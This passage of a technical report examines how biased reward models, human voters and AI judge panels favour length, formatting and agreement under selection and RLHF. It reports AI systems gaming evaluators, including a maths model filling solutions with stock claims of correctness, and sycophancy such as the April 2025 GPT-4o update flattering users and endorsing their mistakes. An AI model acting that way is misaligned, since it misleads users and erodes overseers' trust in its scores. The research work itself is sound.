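Suppose that for each extra standard deviation of length, an answer's true value rises by a points, because longer answers tend to be more complete, and voters add b points of credit that the answer doesn't deserve. The votes reflect the total, so the regression weight γ estimates a + b. In the worked example with normally distributed length, a was −c and b was 1 + c, so the sum was 1 for any c.

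The French votes weakly suggest that *a* is often positive. Among answers shorter than the median, an extra standard deviation of length is associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. This drop is easier to explain if readers wanted completeness, and so cared less about length once an answer had covered the question, than if they liked length for its own sake.

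Rewriting tries to make a equal to zero. If the edit only adds words, any preference for the longer version is bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, but the edits can also add information. In their example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, a stress hormone. Reward models may prefer the longer versions partly because of such details.

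Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information, with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals more often than not, and answers padded with broad, unrelated detail did much worse. Answers that GPT-4 wrote under an instruction to be detailed beat its ordinary answers, which beat its concise ones. So this judge rewards added information and penalises empty length. But the paper measures information by the conditional entropy of the text, roughly how unpredictable the words are given the question, which does not depend on what the reader needed. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, for example, GPT-4 preferred the long discussion and people preferred the short one.

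Bias is easier to establish with an answer key. Fein and colleagues know which maths answers are wrong, so they can call it an error when length or confidence causes a wrong answer to rank above a right one. Cheng and colleagues use the Reddit community's verdicts in the same way, and they got similar results when they used paid online raters as the baseline. But the community's verdicts on quarrels between friends are still opinions, and they reflect the norms of mostly American readers.

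Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with people, which can reveal only the errors that people do not share. People and reward models both chose the structured version about nine times in ten. That could mean that lists are easier to use, or that both groups have the same bias toward tidy-looking text. The comparison would give the same result in either case.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking of models by voters with benchmarks of ability. If voters' preference for formatting were pure bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks, but it did not. For 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 before the correction, 0.703 after removing the effect of formatting, and 0.635 after also removing the effects of length and language features. Removing the effect of formatting lowered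 the correlation with all seven benchmarks they checked, but each difference was within the statistical error. They conclude that their data cannot separate bias from quality, and that doing so requires an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about everyday answers like the one about lentils, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still put the number of days in its fourth paragraph.

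Expert raters are not a simple fix either. *Search Arena* (2025) is a set of more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. Three experts re-judged 100 of the votes and agreed with the users on 68% of those that weren't ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is presumably user error, but only the user knows what the question was for.

Labelers' preference for agreement is the hardest bias to judge. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot felt understood, which is worth something to a person in distress. Part of the higher rating is deserved if true value includes feeling understood, but the higher rating is an error if true value is only whether the advice leads to a good outcome. Collecting more ratings can't settle which definition is right.

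### How common the features already are

Selection can exploit a common feature with few bits, and agreement with the user is common. Naveed and Fain gave the model, without special instructions, questions with two possible answers after a user had stated a view. Its answer matched the user's view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions and 79.9% on another, while a neutral model would match about 50% of the time. Raising these rates to 100% takes between 0.32 and 0.48 bits. Raising the rate from 71.7% to 89.5%, which is how often the model agreed when instructed to flatter, takes only 0.14 bits, half of what keeping the better of two drafts can use.

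Cheng and colleagues tested 11 commercial and open models on stories where the Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the replies that took a clear position. For a model with that average rate, about one bit of selection could be enough to make it side with the writer every time.

The French data give a rough idea of how much answer length varies. The median answer has 691 tokens (words or pieces of words), and half of the answers have between 380 and 1,138. If one model's drafts for a single question varied that much, about half a bit of selection could double their typical length. But these figures pool 116 models and every kind of question, so one model's answers to one question vary less, and doubling their length takes more selection.

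## What happened when answers were selected on biased scores?

By the arithmetic so far, one or two bits of selection should noticeably change how often a model agrees with its users or how long its answers run. Researchers have tested this with real reward models, and companies did something similar with whole models in two public episodes. In the experiments, these features shifted in the directions the scores favored. Some answers got worse in quality, and others improved less than they could have.

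### Agreement with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took quiz questions with known answers and wrote prompts in which a mistaken user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply the model has already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

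The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier reply, and it hardly differed between reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

They drew N answers to each prompt from another model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the winning answer endorsed the user's mistake on more prompts in the group where the average gap favoured agreement, and on fewer in the group where it favoured correction. Since the questions have answer keys, this is also a measure of harm, and harder selection produced more false answers in the first group. The gaps came from a different model's answers, so a developer could measure them in advance and know which prompts were at risk. Under the theory, strong selection can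 reverse the direction that the average gap predicts, but neither group as a whole showed a reversal.

An overall average can hide the damage. Suppose the model endorses 30% of mistakes before selection, and selection raises this to 60% on the 35% of prompts that reward agreement and lowers it to 15% on the rest. The overall rate is then 31%, almost unchanged.

Shapira and colleagues also looked at an open-source version of the same Llama model after further training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm). Over the whole prompt set, it endorsed users' mistakes more often than the model it started from, even though the scores had favored correction on most prompts. This may be because all prompts share the same network weights, so a habit of agreeing that training rewards on some prompts can spread to others. Comparing two finished models cannot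 confirm this.

The 30 to 40% may not come only from a bias toward agreement. A model told to support the user probably also writes more warmly and hedges less, and the paper did not match the two groups of answers for length or sentiment. Reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, which could account for part of the gap. The winning answer endorses something false either way, but a penalty on agreement would not remove a bias toward confident wording.

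### Length

In the classic experiment on length, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data: human labels from WebGPT, upvotes from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model was told to write a better and a worse answer. They compared ordinary PPO training with two procedures based only on length. One draws eight answers and keeps the longest. The other runs PPO with a reward that depends only on how close the answer comes to a target length.

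The table gives the answers' average length in tokens and how often simulated raters preferred them to the starting model's answers. The raters were OpenAI language models used in place of people.

| Preference data | Starting model | Longest of 8 | PPO on length alone | PPO on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 141 (48%) | 118 (56%) | 230 (58%) |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 249 (57%) | 252 (59%) | 257 (58%) |
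| RLCD | 59 | 117 (52%) | 98 (64%) | 94 (63%) |

Keeping the longest of eight answers changes the answer distribution by at most 1.7 bits of KL divergence. That was enough to make WebGPT answers 41% longer and double the length of RLCD answers, but neither set showed a statistically significant gain in preference. On Stack Exchange, the longer answers were preferred more often.

PPO on length alone did about as well as PPO on the reward model in all three settings. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens. They were shorter than answers chosen as the longest of eight but won more often, so something besides length had improved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered training away from repetitive padding and toward fuller description. When they removed the penalty, answers on both WebGPT and RLCD became much longer, and win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT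 and 51% on RLCD.

To see how much of the gain in reward model score came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT and Stack Exchange figures are based on few answers, because training lengthened the answers so much that the length distributions before and after barely overlapped.

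They therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as heavy. This cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120 but changed it little on the other two. The share of the gain that length did not explain became 15%, 57% and 19%. It rose noticeably in one case and fell in another, as one might expect if the score mainly determines the mix of length and other qualities, and the KL budget mainly determines how far the policy moves. The more heavily penalised models won 43 to 45% of comparisons against the ordinary ones.

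Reinforcement learning probably applied far more bits of selection than best-of-8 did. If the lengths of WebGPT answers to one question were normally distributed, a rise of 41 tokens from picking the longest of eight would imply a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. PPO raised the average by 130 tokens, or 4.5 standard deviations, which would take at least 10 nats (about 14 bits). This is only a rough estimate, because real lengths tend to have a longer upper tail than a normal curve, so the same shift would take less selection.

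The labels favored longer answers only mildly, with the longer answer winning 56% of the WebGPT training pairs, 60% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. By the square-root rule, selecting on a score with a correlation of 0.72 shifts length nearly three quarters as much as selecting on length itself. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most training pairs, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

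### Length in newer models

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of candidate answers fixed at eight and changed the score used to choose among them. For each of two open models, it trained an ordinary reward model and a second one with a penalty for scores that answer length could predict. Each reward model picked the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared these picks with answers from the same open model without selection. The last column applies a standard correction for GPT-4's own preference for long answers.

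| Model | Reward model | Average tokens | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 148 | 73.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less length bias | 125 | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 179 | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | Less length bias | 123 | 67.8% | 66.7% |

Answers selected on the biased score still comfortably beat unselected ones, so the bias wasted some of the benefit of selection more than it did harm. With the same eight drafts, the length bias lowered the corrected win rate by about four percentage points and made the answers 18% longer for one model and 46% longer for the other. The Gemma reward model, for example, agreed with the human label 81% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 48% of the time, slightly below chance, when they had preferred the shorter one.

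The same reward models did more damage in training. Zhao and colleagues used them to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to favour the winning answer in each pair. With the ordinary reward models, the trained models' answers averaged 254 and 267 tokens, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers only 62% and 60% of the time. Best-of-8 selection with the same reward models had produced shorter answers and higher win rates.

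They also found that the credit for length rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levels off and sometimes dips for longer answers. The worked example gives every extra word the same credit, so it overstates the effect of this bias under strong selection. A score like this one rewards a policy substantially for lengthening an answer from 40 words to 100, but only a little for going from 300 to 600.

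### What a synthetic gold standard cannot detect

GPT-4 and the simulated raters are language models, and developers train such models partly on human preferences. If these evaluators overrate the same answers as the reward model, some of the bias appears as quality in the win rates. The study of reward model overoptimization by Gao and colleagues has this weakness to a greater degree, because all of its gold labels came from a reward model.

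Write p for the proxy score, g for the gold model's score and v for true value. The proxy's error is then

$$p - v = (p-g) + (g-v).$$

The researchers chose this design because the gold model can easily score any number of answers, which lets them measure the first difference very precisely and track gold scores over a wide range of budgets. But the design treats g as the truth, so the second difference is zero by definition, and the measured fall in gold score under heavy selection comes from the first difference alone.

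Comparing a proxy with a gold model can fail to reveal a bias they share, as the length example from earlier shows. Labelers add a point for each standard deviation of length, but each one lowers the true value to readers by 1.5 points. Suppose a gold model has learned the labelers' taste perfectly, and the proxy is the gold score plus noise. Best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 3.06 points and the gold score by 2.04. The researchers would see the proxy overstate the gain by about a point, correctly blame the noise, and train a better proxy. With almost all of the noise gone, the gold score rises by 2.50 points. But true value falls by 0.51 points with the first proxy and by 0.62 with the second.

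Under this design, some improvements count as errors. If a small proxy doesn't learn to reward length as the gold model does, its scores are closer to what readers want, but its measured error is larger.

A proxy can copy the gold model well whether or not the gold model shares an error with people. The preference for structured answers that people and reward models have in common may be such an error. In a synthetic study, any undeserved part of that preference would show up as quality at every budget. Questions with answer keys, like those Shapira and colleagues used, avoid this problem, but not every question has a key.

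### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. By 27 April the company was changing the model's instructions to limit this behavior, and on 28 April it began to restore an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which users' approval influenced the outcome. During training, the company added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, it ran an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the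 model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it based on the users' response.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and to keep them talking.

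Neither account gives the number of versions, or how far training had moved HH from earlier models. If there were five versions, choosing one through A/B tests applied at most 2.3 bits of selection. Even choosing one from a hundred would apply only 6.6 bits. The training run before the tests could have moved the model much further, but nobody outside the company can calculate how far.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely and, if the first result was sound, picked HH again. OpenAI says that its other evaluations also generally looked good, and that none of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.

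Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse HH's answers were. The evidence of harm is OpenAI's own judgment that the launch was "the wrong call" and public complaints, including one from a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. The people who complained were not a random sample of users. The effect is also hard to isolate, because the update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several of them may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

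The accounts agree that user approval played a large part. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who analyzed HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI or its employees, some of them unnamed. No one has published an experiment that removes the thumbs signal and leaves the other changes in place.

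Restoring the earlier version did not remove the bias either. The company went back to GG, a version from late March with gains in maths, science and coding that it wanted to keep. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. Measuring HH's divergence from GG would therefore have missed whatever flattery GG already contained.

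### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes between two anonymous answers, and companies advertise their places on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and withhold the scores they did not want to publish. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Choosing one of them by votes alone would use at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, of selection. If Meta also relied on other tests, the votes contributed less.

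Two things can raise the winner's score, and one is luck. Singh and colleagues call the resulting scores biased, but in this report's terms this part is selection overstatement, which Russo and Zou's bound covers. If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be 2.0 standard errors too high on average, within the bound of 2.6. On the kind of scale the Arena uses, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 6 points, so luck would add about 13 points. With 30,000 votes, it would add 4.

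The other is voters' taste. Variants of a model can differ in how much bold text they use, how long their answers are and how readily they agree, and the French votes suggest that voters reward at least some of these traits. Selection favours the variant whose style suits voters best, and more votes only make that choice more reliable. The count of 27 does not show how much of any published score came from luck, style or better answers.

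The selection here is between models, so the bits do not translate into a limit per answer. A company applies at most 4.75 bits of selection once, when it chooses among the 27 variants, and the winning variant's style then appears in everything it writes. All 27 variants may also be far from the model they started from, and the 4.75 bits do not include that distance.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Three variants allow 1.6 bits of selection, a third of what 27 variants allow. If the variants were equally good, luck would inflate the best one's score by 0.85 standard errors instead of 2.0, so 42% of the overstatement would remain. If a stylistic feature decided the votes and was normally distributed among the variants, the shift toward it would also fall to 42% of its size. Publishing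 every score would let readers correct for luck but not identify which variants voters had overrated.

Private testing was only one of the advantages the paper describes. The Arena also showed some companies' models to voters far more often than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% in a controlled experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could therefore gain a lot on the leaderboard without choosing among variants, and some high-scoring models are simply more capable. Some of the paper's authors have submitted their own models to the Arena, and they say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than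 its proprietary rivals.

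## Do more labelers or more reward models remove a bias?

Averaging the scores of several judges, whether they are labelers, reward models, or language models asked to score answers, reduces the mistakes that differ between them but not the ones they share. This is why averaging a hundred ratings did not remove the credit for length in the earlier examples. Language models also share many of their mistakes, so averaging a panel of them removes less noise than averaging the same number of independent judges would.

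### The effective number of judges

Suppose J judges score the same answer, each with an error of variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the summed errors has J variance terms of σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

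J_eff is the *effective number* of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. With ρ = 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 10/3.7 ≈ 2.7 independent ones. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent judges.

| Judges | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
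| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In the length example with c = 0.5, a labeler's error is 1.5 times length plus noise, and these two parts have variances of 2.25 and 1. All labelers share the length part, so the errors of any two have a correlation of 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. Averaging 100 labelers therefore reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.44 labelers with independent errors, which explains why averaging 100 ratings improved true value so little in that example.

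The formula uses the correlation between judges' errors, not between their scores. Two excellent judges give highly correlated scores because both follow the true value, and this correlation is harmless. To measure the correlation between errors, researchers need correct answers to compare the scores with.

### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions with an answer key. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers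 more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each model's error was its rating minus a human rating of the same pair, and the errors of two models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, any number of such models is equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation is probably overstated, because any mistake in the human rating enters every model's error.

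In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They measured how much two models agree, including on wrong options, beyond what the models' accuracies alone would produce. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more alike, even when they came from different developers.

They also showed that model judges favour models that resemble them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Across nine judges, the score a judge gave a model correlated with how similar the two were, at 0.84 on average. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

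A recent benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more overlap. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%, but nothing in the votes showed which one to believe. (Some of the shared "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same.)

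*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a panel. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. On the main data set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as only 2.18 independent judges. Five judges already counted as 1.96, and a larger panel with the same average correlation could not exceed about 2.6.

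The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the judges' mistakes on those items were choosing "contradiction" when another answer was right, which looks like a shared bias.

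Human annotators in the same study had a higher effective number, 5.79, so their errors overlapped less. But the study defined the right answer as the one most annotators chose, so a bias that most of them held could not count as an error. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about biases such as a preference for length.

### Shared and separate errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this correlation to selection. They write judge j's score for an answer as true value, plus an offset for the question, plus an error that depends on the answer and averages zero over the candidates. Suppose the last part consists of a component c that all judges share and a component $u_j$ of judge j's own, and that these components are independent. The average error then has variance

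$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. They measure *disagreement* as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean. If the offsets are the same for all judges, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error c does not appear here, so we cannot judge whether a panel's average is accurate from how closely its members agree.

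Afrin and Shihab's main theorem is about best-of-K. If the panel's average error is sub-Gaussian with squared spread v, then the selected answer's average score exceeds its true value by at most the offset plus $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. They call this excess "overstatement", but it is larger than the selection overstatement defined earlier because it includes systematic bias.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $z_k$ be the panel's average error on draft k. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the $z_k$. For any positive λ, $e^{\lambda \max z_k}$ is at most the sum of all the $e^{\lambda z_k}$, whose expected value is at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

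$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k z_k\bigr]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

which is the expression from the KL bound on the error, with log K in place of the divergence. Minimising over λ as before gives √(2v log K).

A similar argument bounds how much true value we lose by picking the winner instead of the best draft. The winner's true value plus error is at least the best draft's true value plus error, so the loss is at most the winner's error minus the best draft's error. The offset cancels in this subtraction, as it did in the lentil table, and the average loss is at most 2√(2v log K).

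Adding judges tightens the best-of-K bound in the same way as cutting the budget. At ρ = 0.3, an unlimited panel multiplies v by 0.3, which tightens the bound as much as cutting the budget from 4 bits to 1.2. More judges can't tighten it beyond that, so any further tightening requires a smaller budget.

In the length example, the best-of-16 bound is 4.2 points with one labeler and 3.5 with a hundred. If the labelers weighed length as readers do, the bound with a hundred labelers would be a tenth of the bound with one.

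Only errors that vary among answers to the same question affect which draft is chosen, but Kim and colleagues and Kohli measured correlation across questions. A panel's effective number of independent members could therefore be higher or lower when choosing among drafts than their results imply. Afrin and Shihab describe an audit by Landesberg (2026), on 5,000 chatbot prompts, in which the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels greatly overstated how well the judge chose among four answers to the same prompt.

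### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot estimate c from the judges' scores without outside information or extra assumptions. Suppose we choose any function h of the answer that averages zero over the candidates, add h to every answer's true value, and subtract h from every judge's error. No score changes, because each score is the sum of true value, offset and error. The differences between judges' errors also stay the same, because every judge's error changes by the same amount. But the shared error changes by h.

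Two judges and the three lentil answers are enough to show it. In the table, the offset is included in the shared error.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, version 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared error, version 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| True value, version 2 | 5.83 | 5.33 | 6.83 |
| Shared error, version 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Judge 1's own error | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Judge 2's own error | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
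| Judge 1's score | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Judge 2's score | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Disagreement | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In version 1 the judges share a taste for length and C is the worst answer. In version 2 they share only a constant offset and C is the best. The scores and the judges' disagreement are the same in both versions. Adding more judges would not help, because the same h can be subtracted from any number of errors. Since h is arbitrary, any ranking of the three answers is consistent with some split of the same scores into quality and error.

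Extra assumptions can make it possible to separate quality from the influences that judges share. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, a 2026 method that models judges' scores as a mixture of a hidden quality and hidden shared influences, and recovers the quality if the model is right. The developer then has to justify the model using more than the scores.

Researchers often estimate judges' errors by subtracting a stronger judge's score from each judge's score. If this reference score has independent noise with variance τ², the same noise enters every measured error and raises the measured variance of the panel's average error by τ². Disagreement among the judges stays the same, so the added noise looks like a bias they share. Using two references with independent errors removes this distortion.

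Comparing the panel with a stronger judge does not reveal a bias they share, and the same is true of a synthetic gold model. The choice of reference matters in practice because two held-out reference models from different families can rank the same answers differently. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### A theorem that ensembles converge to the ideal

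Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a policy trained with a KL penalty on the average score of n reward models, which are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs. They prove that as n grows, the policy's true value converges to that of a policy trained on true value itself, and the gap shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

The proof first shows that the gap is at most the product of a constant that depends on λ, the spread of true value, and the root-mean-square error of the scores on the reference policy's answers. The errors of independent, unbiased reward models partly cancel when their scores are averaged, so this root-mean-square error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and using four times as many reward models halves the bound.

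The step that matters is the condition $\mathbb{E}[r_i]=r^*$, which requires the reward models' average score for every answer to equal its true value. Suppose instead that their average is true value plus a bias whose root mean square is B, after removing the constant offset. If each model also has noise with standard deviation s, the error of the average of n models is

$$\sqrt{B^2+\frac{s^2}{n}} .$$

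For the lentil credits, B is 1.31. If s = 1, the error is 1.65 with one reward model, 1.35 with ten, and 1.31 with an unlimited number.

The ensemble still converges, but to the ideal policy for the biased score. If the three lentil answers are equally likely at first and λ = 1, training on true value raises the average true value from 6 to 6.58. Training on the average of an unlimited number of reward models that include the length credit lowers it to 5.60.

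Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such biases to future work. They give repeated training runs as their example of independent draws, but such runs usually share one set of labels. The average of the runs then reflects those labels, so if the labels favour longer answers, the condition fails however many runs there are.

The theorem does explain why ensembles help when reward models differ by chance, and there is good evidence that they do.

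### What happened when developers used panels

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out labels. But when two that started from different pretrained models were each used to pick the best of the same 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

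Averaging five reward models reduced this kind of error. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the selected answers beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have overrated the same answers. But a language model that had not seen those labels also rated the ensembles above single models.

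Reinforcement learning exposed the errors that the reward models shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were lists, among both the ones labelers preferred and the ones they rejected. After training, about half of the answers were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three individual members. If the starting model used lists about as often as the labeled data did, this increase took less than one bit of selection. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded summary quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

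In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths. The reward was an evaluator model's log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when training on the real answers. When they continued training long after that, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of stock phrases asserting that the answer had to be correct.

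They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model in training and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. Averaging logarithms is a fairly strict rule, since three evaluators at 99% and one at 1% give the same reward as four at about 31%. The model nevertheless found phrasing that most of the evaluators endorsed. (Showing the evaluators some true answers did prevent most of the collapse.)

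Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number in a similar setting. They used five public reward models from three families, two small models to write answers, and a separate reward model as the stand-in for true value. Panels of four had an effective number of about 1.5. With best-of-32, moving from one judge to four reduced the excess of the score over the stand-in from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss compared with the best available draft fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The larger panels overestimated the stand-in by less, but they were not much better at picking drafts. The study tested small panels on 200 prompts and measured errors against a single learned reference.

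They also ran a maths test with an answer key, which avoids that last problem. There were 120 problems with 32 drafts each. Choosing drafts by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct draft. Panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The drafts came from a very weak model that solved only 3% of problems, so the size of these effects may not hold for better models.

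### Penalties for disagreement

A developer might try to make a panel more cautious by lowering an answer's score when the judges disagree about it. One common rule subtracts the standard deviation of the judges' scores from their mean. In the notation above, the result for one answer is

$$\text{true value}+\text{offset}+c+\bar u-\mathrm{sd}(u_1,\dots,u_J),$$

again assuming equal offsets. The penalty depends only on the judges' separate errors, so the shared error c stays in the score at full strength.

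The penalty for disagreement can even help a biased answer win. Suppose three judges rate two replies to the user who thinks cooked lentils keep for three weeks. A blunt correction gets 5, 7 and 9, because the judges differ on how much bluntness matters. A fluent reply that agrees with the user gets 6.4, 6.5 and 6.6. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so the correction wins. After subtracting the standard deviations, 1.63 and 0.08, the scores are 5.37 and 6.42, so the reply that agrees with the user wins.

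Disagreement penalties can still help where judges make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for their smaller reward models on summaries, where chance differences were probably larger. Overall, though, the rules differed little, and the mean was usually best or close to it. In the maths test by Afrin and Shihab, none of the five alternatives to the plain mean, including one with a disagreement penalty, picked correct answers significantly more often. Kohli found that weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the right answers.

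Training can also make the signal less reliable. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data but underestimate it far from that data. Optimization moves a policy's answers away from the data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction and therefore agree.

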